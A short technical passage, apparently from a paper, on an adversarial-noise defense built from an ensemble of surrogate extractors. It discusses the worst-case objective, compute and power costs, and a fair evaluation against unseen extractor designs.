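The worst-case objective would therefore suit a defender who has to expect either design. But a single very robust surrogate could take up most of the noise budget, as in the game above, so the defender should include one only if attackers are likely to have something similar.

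With five extractors, training and each step of the noise calculation would take roughly five times as long, but all of this work happens before the protected model runs. The generator needs no extra circuits, and at the same amplitude it should draw about as much power as before.

A fair test would compare the ensemble with its best single member at equal noise power, on extractors not used in the calculation. A separately trained Transformer would be a useful first case, but the ensemble already includes that design, so the test also needs an extractor with a design the ensemble lacks, such as one with attention layers and CTC decoding.
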